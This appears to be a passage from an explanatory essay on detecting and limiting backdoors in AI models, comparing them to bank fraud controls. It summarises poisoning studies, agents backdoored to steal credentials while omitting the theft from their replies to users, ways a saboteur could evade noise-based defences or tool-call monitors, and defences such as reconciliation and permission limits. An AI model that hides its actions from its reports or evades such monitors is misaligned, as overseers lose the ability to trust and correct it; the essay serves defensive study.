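Even a small tolerance can let a trainer make a large change over many checks. Suppose honest repeats of one stretch of training differ by up to 0.001 in a particular weight, so the auditor accepts any difference of that size. The auditor starts each repeat from the trainer's own previous checkpoint, so a trainer who adds 0.001 in the same direction every time can move the weight by 1 over 1,000 stretches and pass every check, if training doesn't pull it back. Without tampering, the differences go in both directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.03. An auditor who added up the differences could catch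 this simple attack, but an attacker could spread less steady changes across billions of weights.

A trainer can also supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure, and a client can check this proof without repeating the training. The check needs no tolerance, but producing the proof is extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples for a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 42 years.

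Some chips can certify which program they ran, and this takes much less computation. Training on them is somewhat slower than usual, and the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the certifying key from even one chip.

Whichever method the auditor uses, they can establish at most that the trainer followed the stated procedure with the stated inputs. If the approved data contain poisoned examples, repeating the training exactly produces the same backdoor, and the hashes match.

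### Random numbers nobody could choose

Repeating a training run with the trainer's own random numbers has the same weakness. If the trainer hid a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers that set the first layer, an auditor who reuses those numbers will reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies.

In the first, the verifier supplies the random numbers. For example, the bank could send Snoogle a seed along with the loan data. This protects the bank against Snoogle but not against its own employees, since whoever picks the numbers could plant a backdoor.

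In the second, the trainer proves that it drew the numbers correctly. One practical step towards this is to require the trainer to produce all of them from a short seed, using a public generator that both sides agreed on beforehand. The trainer then can't choose the numbers individually and can only try different seeds. In the earlier example of a first layer that compresses 10,000 inputs to 100, a random layer had about a 2<sup>−10,000</sup> chance of working with a given backdoor key. If the generator's output behaves like true random numbers, the trainer has no realistic chance of finding a seed that produces such a layer.

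The third remedy is for several parties to generate the numbers together, in a way that works as long as one of them is honest. Suppose the bank, Snoogle and an auditor secretly choose the digits 7, 5 and 9. They add the digits to get 21 and keep the last digit, 1. The result is random if at least one of them chose at random and the others chose without knowing that digit.

To stop the last party from adjusting their choice, each party first publishes a hash of their choice and reveals the choice only after all the hashes are published. Each party adds a long random string before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched. A party might still refuse to reveal their choice after working out that the result would be inconvenient, so the parties need to agree in advance that a refusal counts as failing the check.

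A jointly drawn seed also stops a trainer from running the training many times and keeping the version that suits them, which matters for ordinary poisoning. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' comparisons, four runs had the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in the seed. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, but the final training errors were within 0.007 of one another. A poisoner who could choose the seed would keep the run with the most successful backdoor, and nobody would notice anything odd in the log of training errors. The parties should draw the seed once, after fixing the data and the code.

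Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training takes the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training. They see a more serious difficulty when the supplier provides expertise as well as computing power. To check that Snoogle followed the right procedure, the bank must know what that procedure is. If the bank hired Snoogle to work out the procedure, it has no agreed one to compare the training run with. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this problem open, although this is the usual case for companies that buy a language model.

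### Why no amount of poison is too small to matter

A clerk who finds a €40 difference in an account of €1 billion may write it off. Investigating would cost more than €40, and the bank will probably lose no more than that. Accountants call a difference material if it is large enough to affect a decision. Banks can set a threshold for materiality because the possible loss from most differences depends on their size.

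The harm from poisoned training data does not depend on its share of the total in this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

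With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, the equivalent of €1,600 in €1 billion.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which other researchers have found harder to plant.

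A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined a more harmful planted behaviour, which was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger and counted a success if at least one attempt issued the command to download and run the program.

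When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned, the largest agent showed the backdoored behavior on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger could occur in a normal request, and on 10.5% if the trigger was a rare string. Larger models were more vulnerable. On clean inputs, the poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the rare string. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the text, and on 0.8% with twenty times as much poison. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the lower rate with more poison suggests that chance had a large effect. This behaviour appears to need far more poison than gibberish does, but the results don't establish a safe amount.

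Fine-tuning has another threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Above 750, its success still depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The minimum therefore varies with the behaviour and the stage of training, and a developer does not know which behaviour an attacker wants.

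Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to help. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model's training data contained about 260 million documents. An auditor would have to read roughly 3 million of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

Automatic filters can scan every document, but they have to catch almost all the poisoned ones. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker can publish 25,000 and still get 250 through. Hu and colleagues found that documents written as ordinary prose planted the behaviour more effectively than imitation conversations did, and prose gives a filter less to detect. An attacker may also be able to publish enough documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison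 about 0.27% of one common training dataset.

A developer should therefore accept no unexplained difference between the data it approved and the data used to train the model. Hashes make this standard practical, because a program can compare hundreds of millions of them and find a single extra document. But the comparison cannot detect poisoned content that was already on a web page when the developer collected the page.

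The developer needs to keep the data as well as the hashes so that, if an investigation later reveals a trigger, staff can search for the documents that contain it, find out where they came from and see which other models were trained on them. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards.

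### Who keeps the record

At Barings, Leeson both traded and ran the back office that recorded his trades. An AI developer has the same problem if one engineer can replace a model file and also enter the new file's hash in the log. The file and the log will match, so comparing them won't reveal the replacement. Checks fail in the same way if the person who runs the training can also edit the list of approved documents or the record of where the seed came from.

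SLSA's higher levels separate some of these powers, since the build system writes the provenance record and a second person approves each change to the code. But the build system has an administrator, who by SLSA's own definition may be able to tamper with builds. A developer can limit the risk by sending each hash outside the company as soon as it exists, to a customer, an auditor or a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that signs models using a public log. An insider could still make a false entry when the hash is first recorded, but could not change an entry later without being noticed.

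The outside copy is weaker evidence than a clearing house's statement, because the outsider who holds the hash knows only what the developer sent. If an engineer tampers with a checkpoint before hashing it, the outsider will store the hash of the tampered checkpoint.

Some records of a training run come from outside the developer. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider receives a bill, and an unlogged run would appear on it as computing time beyond the total for the logged runs. This could expose a second full training run, but probably not a short round of fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Adding a signature check to a finished model file requires no training. A developer that owns its chips receives no such bill.

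Repeating the training is the only check in the table in which a second party produces the result independently. But the auditor still needs the data, the code and the seed. If these all come from the engineer who ran the training, the auditor will only reproduce the result of whatever that engineer chose to supply.

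## Checking a model's answers and actions as they are produced

A bank checks a trader by comparing what the trader has done with evidence from outside the trading desk. The bank can't list everything the trader would do, but this check doesn't require it to. Nobody can list everything a model would do either, but a company could check the model in the same way, one answer or action at a time, if it had something independent to compare each one with.

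A bank could check a yes-or-no decision with a second model. In this invented example, the bank runs Snoogle's loan model and one from an unrelated supplier on 50,000 applications. Of these, 200 come from customers of the profile-cleaning service, whom a model without the backdoor would refuse. If the two models also disagree on 6% of the other applications, the bank has about 3,200 disagreements, or breaks, to review. About one in sixteen breaks is a cleaned application, compared with one in 250 of all applications. The staff who review the breaks don't need to know that a backdoor exists, because they only have to judge each loan on its merits.

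The bank needs a second model and 3,200 reviews for this check, which fails if the same saboteur reached both suppliers. The models are also expected to disagree often even without sabotage. Reviewers who see thousands of innocent disagreements may stop looking closely, as the staff at UBS did with their breaks.

### Correcting an answer without finding the backdoor

For some calculations, a user can get an independent answer from the suspect model itself. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this, adapted from a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s to correct faulty programs. The paper compares the method to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

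Suppose a model is meant to multiply a whole number from 0 to 99 by 17 and keep the last two digits. The right answer for 42 is 14, because 17 × 42 = 714. A saboteur has made the model answer 99 for 42, but it answers every other input correctly, so it is wrong on 1% of inputs.

A user who wants the answer for 42 doesn't ask for it directly. They pick a random number *r* from 0 to 99, ask the model for two other answers, and subtract:

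*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

All the sums wrap round at 100. If *r* is 75, then 42 + 75 = 117, which becomes 17. The model answers 89 for 17 and 75 for 75, and 89 − 75 = 14, which is the right answer for 42.

The subtraction works because the true rule is linear, so multiplying a sum by 17 gives the same result as multiplying each part by 17 and adding. It defeats the saboteur because *r* and 42 + *r* are each random, so the saboteur's choice of 42 has no influence on which two inputs the model receives. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong on each input, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. In this example, it is wrong only when *r* = 0 or *r* = 42.

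The user can repeat the calculation with 11 different random numbers and take the most common result. This answer is wrong only if at least six of the 11 results are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 100 million. With only a hundred possible inputs, the user could test them all instead, but the probabilities are the same for forty-digit inputs, when nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. The method gives the user the right answer without revealing whether the model has a backdoor.

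### What has to be true of the right answers

The method needs a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can check with a random sample. It also needs the true answers to follow a known kind of rule, such as a linear one. This second condition is an assumption about the world, so a saboteur who controls every weight in the model still can't change whether it holds.

Ordinary quantities are harder to handle than numbers that wrap round. Suppose a model accepts incomes up to €100,000 and a customer earns €90,000. Adding a random amount of up to €100,000 usually gives an income above the maximum, where nobody has checked the model's accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore pick two random points on a straight line with the customer's application, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. They draw a line through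 the model's two answers and read off the value for the customer. They repeat this many times and take the median.

As the number of inputs grows, the number of queries stays the same but the errors get larger. When a model has many inputs, nearly all of the permitted range is close to its edge. In a 20-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 3.4% of the radius. The two points therefore tend to be close together and far from an application near the centre, so a small error in either answer tilts the line and changes the result a lot. The basic theorem requires the model's ordinary answers to be 20*n* times as precise as the corrected ones, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, a user who wants corrected answers accurate to within €400 needs a model that is normally accurate to within €1.

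A saboteur can still choose where the answer falls within that €400 margin. A more elaborate version of the method stops them from pushing the average up or down, as long as the errors in the real data are benign. Much more precision is lost when the rule is curved instead of straight. With 20 inputs and a cubic rule, the errors can grow by a factor of about 6 million, ignoring constants.

When a model gives yes-or-no answers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can rebuild an entire clean model. They query the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then use their own data to measure how much each one matters. The rebuilt model is almost the same whichever accurate model they start with, so a saboteur gains nothing by choosing one accurate model over another.

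The theorem's conditions are very strict, however. Suppose an application consists of 64 yes-or-no answers, and the right decision always follows from checking at most six of them in turn. The theorem requires every combination of answers to be equally likely, which is not true of real applicants. The suspect model must also be wrong on at most about 7 applications in a million, so a loan model that is right 95% of the time is far too inaccurate. And a bank that knew repayment followed such a simple rule would have little reason to hire Snoogle.

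Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that when the true answers have no structure, a user who can only query the model gains essentially nothing over training a new one from scratch. Open-ended text has some structure, but nobody knows how to write a legal question as the difference between two random questions, or how to subtract one answer from another to get legal advice. There is often no single right answer either, so 11 good letters to a landlord would all differ and a majority vote could not choose among them.

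A user can rephrase the question and compare the answers. But this check can miss a backdoor whose trigger stays the same when the question is rephrased, such as the subject, the customer or the date.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. The user runs the model many times, adding a little random noise to the input each time, and takes the average or the most common answer. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this method in 2022 as a way to neutralise backdoors like the ones they had designed. If a customer of Snoogle has hidden a signature in the last digits of an application, random changes to those digits make the signature invalid, so the planted check no longer responds.

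The noise has to be slightly larger than the change the trigger makes, so the user needs to know how large that change can be. A saboteur who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger to survive it, for example by altering a few figures a lot instead of many figures a little. The bank could add more noise, but enough to disrupt every possible trigger might make the model useless for honest applications.

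Smoothing also assumes that the model is right about most inputs close to the one being checked. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a saboteur can make it wrong about all of them. Suppose Snoogle wants to favour one customer, whose application contains 20 figures, and the bank's noise covers a tenth of the range of each figure. The noise could then produce only 10<sup>−20</sup> of all possible applications. The model could be wrong about all of these without any measurable loss of accuracy, and the majority vote would confirm the wrong answer.

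The correction method avoids this because it sends the model random inputs from the whole range. The saboteur would have to ruin the model's accuracy to corrupt its answers to most of those inputs, and the bank would notice.

### Judging one input at a time

A company may be content to recognise a triggered input when it arrives, even if it can't correct the answer. This is easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, because the defender has the suspicious input in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the task as a game:

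1. The attacker chooses an honest function from a known class, along with the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. A referee draws one of those inputs at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the honest function on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which pair it is.

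A defender who guesses is right half the time. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of being right is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Take rules of the form "approve anyone who earns at least *T*". For one applicant, some value of *T* gives approval and another gives refusal. For two applicants with different incomes, no value approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one. This class therefore has a VC dimension of 1. Neural networks are much more flexible, and their VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights.

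The defender relearns the suspect function from many random samples of inputs and the function's answers to them. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer for the input being checked, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. In an inflexible class, a function with one odd exception is unusual, so relearning from ordinary examples won't reproduce the exception.

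According to the proof, the defender fails with probability at most about 15 × VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender fails at most about 0.015% of the time with a VC dimension of 10, and at most about 1.5% of the time with a VC dimension of 1,000. At 100,000, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. A rarer trigger lowers ε, which helps the defender in this game, although it would make the backdoor harder to find by testing.

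The result depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the honest function, they could give the honest function an odd exception and create the backdoored function by moving that exception elsewhere. The defender could not tell the two apart. The theorem therefore applies to a saboteur who learns which customer to favour only after the honest model exists, but not to one who plans the whole model around a trigger they chose.

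The defence can also take far too long to run. It is fast for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for circuits in general, meaning any reasonably sized arrangement of yes-or-no operations.

In the proof, the honest function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they alter the key so that it still produces the answer to every other input but reveals nothing about the answer to the trigger. They then insert the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscate the resulting function. To recognise the trigger, the defender would have to know its right answer, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss without the original key.

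Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all of them. Networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues found a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance that an input reaches a particular answer 40 questions deep is 2<sup>−40</sup>. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one input in a billion goes that deep. A rare exception has to be deep in the tree, so the defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path. No comparable method is known for language models.

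### Comparing an agent's report with its actions

An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other programs to run a command, send a message or make a payment. These calls pass through software that the company controls, so the company can examine them without understanding the model.

The credential-stealing agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built show why an agent's own account of its actions is not enough. When the trigger was present, 95% to 97% of the malicious calls came alongside the correct one. In 1,000 triggered tests on each of six versions at the standard setting, no reply to the user mentioned the malicious call. The researchers had not rewarded the agents for hiding it, but they had taken the replies in the poisoned training examples unchanged from clean conversations, so the agents learned to describe only the legitimate work. The original model, given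 the same call in its history, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

The researchers also built a monitor that checks every call before it runs. A small classifier first rates the call as safe, warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. They tested the monitor on 10,007 calls.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
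|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge made detection slightly worse than having no judge, because it cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

The legitimate calls included thousands of different commands, but the malicious ones all used the same command in different conversations. The 100% therefore means the monitor recognised one command every time. It is encouraging that the classifier had not been trained on that command, but how well it would detect other kinds of theft is unknown. Pallakonda and colleagues also cite an attack by Zhang and Pei in which agents leaked users' information through calls disguised as ordinary searches, and several existing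 filters failed to stop it.

With a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 35 false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for long enough.

The monitor has to judge whether a call looks suspicious, but a reconciliation could apply a stricter test. The company could require the agent to list every call it made, then compare the list with a log kept by the program that ran the calls. The two should match exactly, just as a trader's report should match the bank's settlement records. The comparison would reveal the credential theft on the first triggered request, because the log would contain a call that the agent hadn't listed.

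A saboteur could respond by training the agent to list the extra call under an innocent description. The list would then match the log, so the company also has to compare the log with what the user asked for. Some actions also leave a record with an outsider, which protects the company if someone tampers with its logs.

| Action | Record outside the agent's control | What to compare | What could still get through |
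|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank statement | Payee and amount with an approved invoice | A false invoice that someone approved |
| Email | Mail server's log | Recipients with those the user named | A secret hidden in the wording of a permitted message |
| Upload | Network log | Destination and size with the approved transfer | Data sent to an approved service where the attacker has an account |
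| Deleting files | Backup from the night before | Missing files with the requested deletions | Files that nobody had backed up |

These comparisons are usually quick, but most happen after the action. A bank that finds a hidden futures position overnight can close it in the morning. A company can replace a stolen password or restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a leaked trade secret. It has to make the comparison before running any call it can't reverse, and accept the delay.

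### Outputs that never settle

A false trading record eventually causes a mismatch in reconciliation because the clearing house demands the money it is owed. Much of a language model's output creates no such obligation to anyone.

When a model advises a company to choose one supplier over another, the company can later see how the chosen supplier performed, but not how the rejected one would have. A model that favoured a particular firm only when a trigger was present could therefore give bad advice many times before anyone had grounds to complain. Each recommendation might also be defensible on its own, since reasonable advisers disagree.

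Code is easier to check, because the text is permanent and the company can run it. Tests compare the program's results with known answers, which is a limited form of reconciliation. But a program with a deliberately weakened security check still gives the right results to honest users. The weakness does no harm until someone exploits it, perhaps years later, and then it looks like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer can read the code before that happens, but has to recognise the flaw.

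Persuasion changes what someone believes, and there is no record of what they would have believed otherwise. A company with many users could randomly assign them to two models and survey their opinions afterwards. This could reveal a bias that affects everyone, but a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million would not noticeably change the average.

### Bank controls that do not need inspection

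Banks also use controls that limit the damage from a position they have not found. Supervisors have begun to apply similar thinking to AI. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, which succeeded the 2011 letter SR 11-7, suggests that a bank might limit the use of a model or monitor it more closely if it must use the model before validating it. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but tells banks to choose suitable controls for them. An opinion article in American Banker objected that the regulators had removed the old framework for such models without replacing it.

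In November 2026, the OCC issued a partial replacement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI in general. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC notes that a simple program that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. Still, the principle suits the problem of backdoors, because a bank can work out what a model's permissions would allow even if it can't work out what is in the weights.

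The equivalent of a bank's position limit is a limit on what an agent is permitted to do. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to €10,000 a day and reconciles its payments within two days. A backdoor can then cost the company at most €20,000 before someone has a chance to notice, however well the saboteur hid it. The payment system itself has to enforce the limit, based on the money that actually leaves. Kerviel and Adoboli stayed within their limits on paper because their banks measured positions that included invented trades.

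When many agents run the same model, the company needs a limit on their total payments as well as a limit for each agent. Traders rarely all turn dishonest on the same day, but 500 copies of a model with a date trigger would. If each could pay out €10,000 a day, together they could pay out €10 million in two days. A limit in euros is little help if the harm isn't proportional to the amount. For example, an agent that may send any message may be able to leak a password, which can do a lot of harm even though it is short.

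To separate duties, the company can have one model propose a payment and someone else approve it. A person or a model from another supplier is a safer approver than another copy of the same model, because a trigger in the invoice could activate both copies. Approval becomes a weaker control when the approver stops paying attention or can't judge what they are approving, as with a subtle flaw in code. The company can also keep passwords in a separate program that uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent has none to leak.

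Banks make traders take leave because a fraud like Kerviel's needs constant upkeep, and whoever covers the desk may get questions that expose it. A company can similarly replace a model with a different one for two weeks. This could expose an agent that had been altering the accounts every month to hide an earlier theft. But most backdoors need no upkeep, so the trigger works just as well when the model is put back into use.

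The bank is unlikely to learn much from the substitute's results either. In the earlier example, Snoogle's customers raised the bank's default rate from 3% to 3.4% on 50,000 loans a year. In two weeks the bank makes about 1,900 loans, so it would expect 58 defaults with a model without a backdoor and 65 with Snoogle's. The count typically varies by seven or eight by chance, and the defaults would take months to appear.

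Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A company could also set aside money, or buy insurance, for the largest loss its limits allow. For the 500 payment agents, that would be €10 million rather than a small multiple of €20,000, because the losses would come all at once. Capital pays for harm but does not prevent it. It works best when the harm is financial and falls on the company, and it helps much less when a customer's medical records have been made public.

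Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that US examiners have also been asking banks whether they can shut an AI system down in an emergency. A shutdown switch can stop a backdoor that acts repeatedly, but only after someone notices a problem.

Outcomes analysis could reveal the extra defaults. Over a full year, Snoogle's customers would add about 200, while chance typically moves the total by only 38. To rule out a weak economy as the cause, the bank could randomly assign applications to Snoogle's model or another supplier's, so that both faced the same conditions. With 25,000 loans from each, Snoogle's model would produce about 97 more defaults, roughly two and a half times the typical chance difference. This would not prove sabotage, because a model that hasn't been sabotaged can still be slightly worse than another.

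The bank may learn more from the individual loans than from the total. The Federal Reserve counts outlier analysis, the study of unusual cases, as a form of outcomes analysis. If most people who default make at least a few payments first, a hundred borrowers who never made one would stand out. The bank could then look for what their applications had in common.

All of this depends on the saboteur using the backdoor often. Someone who uses it once, to steal a signing key or get an enormous loan approved, leaves only one bad outcome to analyse, and the bank discovers it only after the harm is done.
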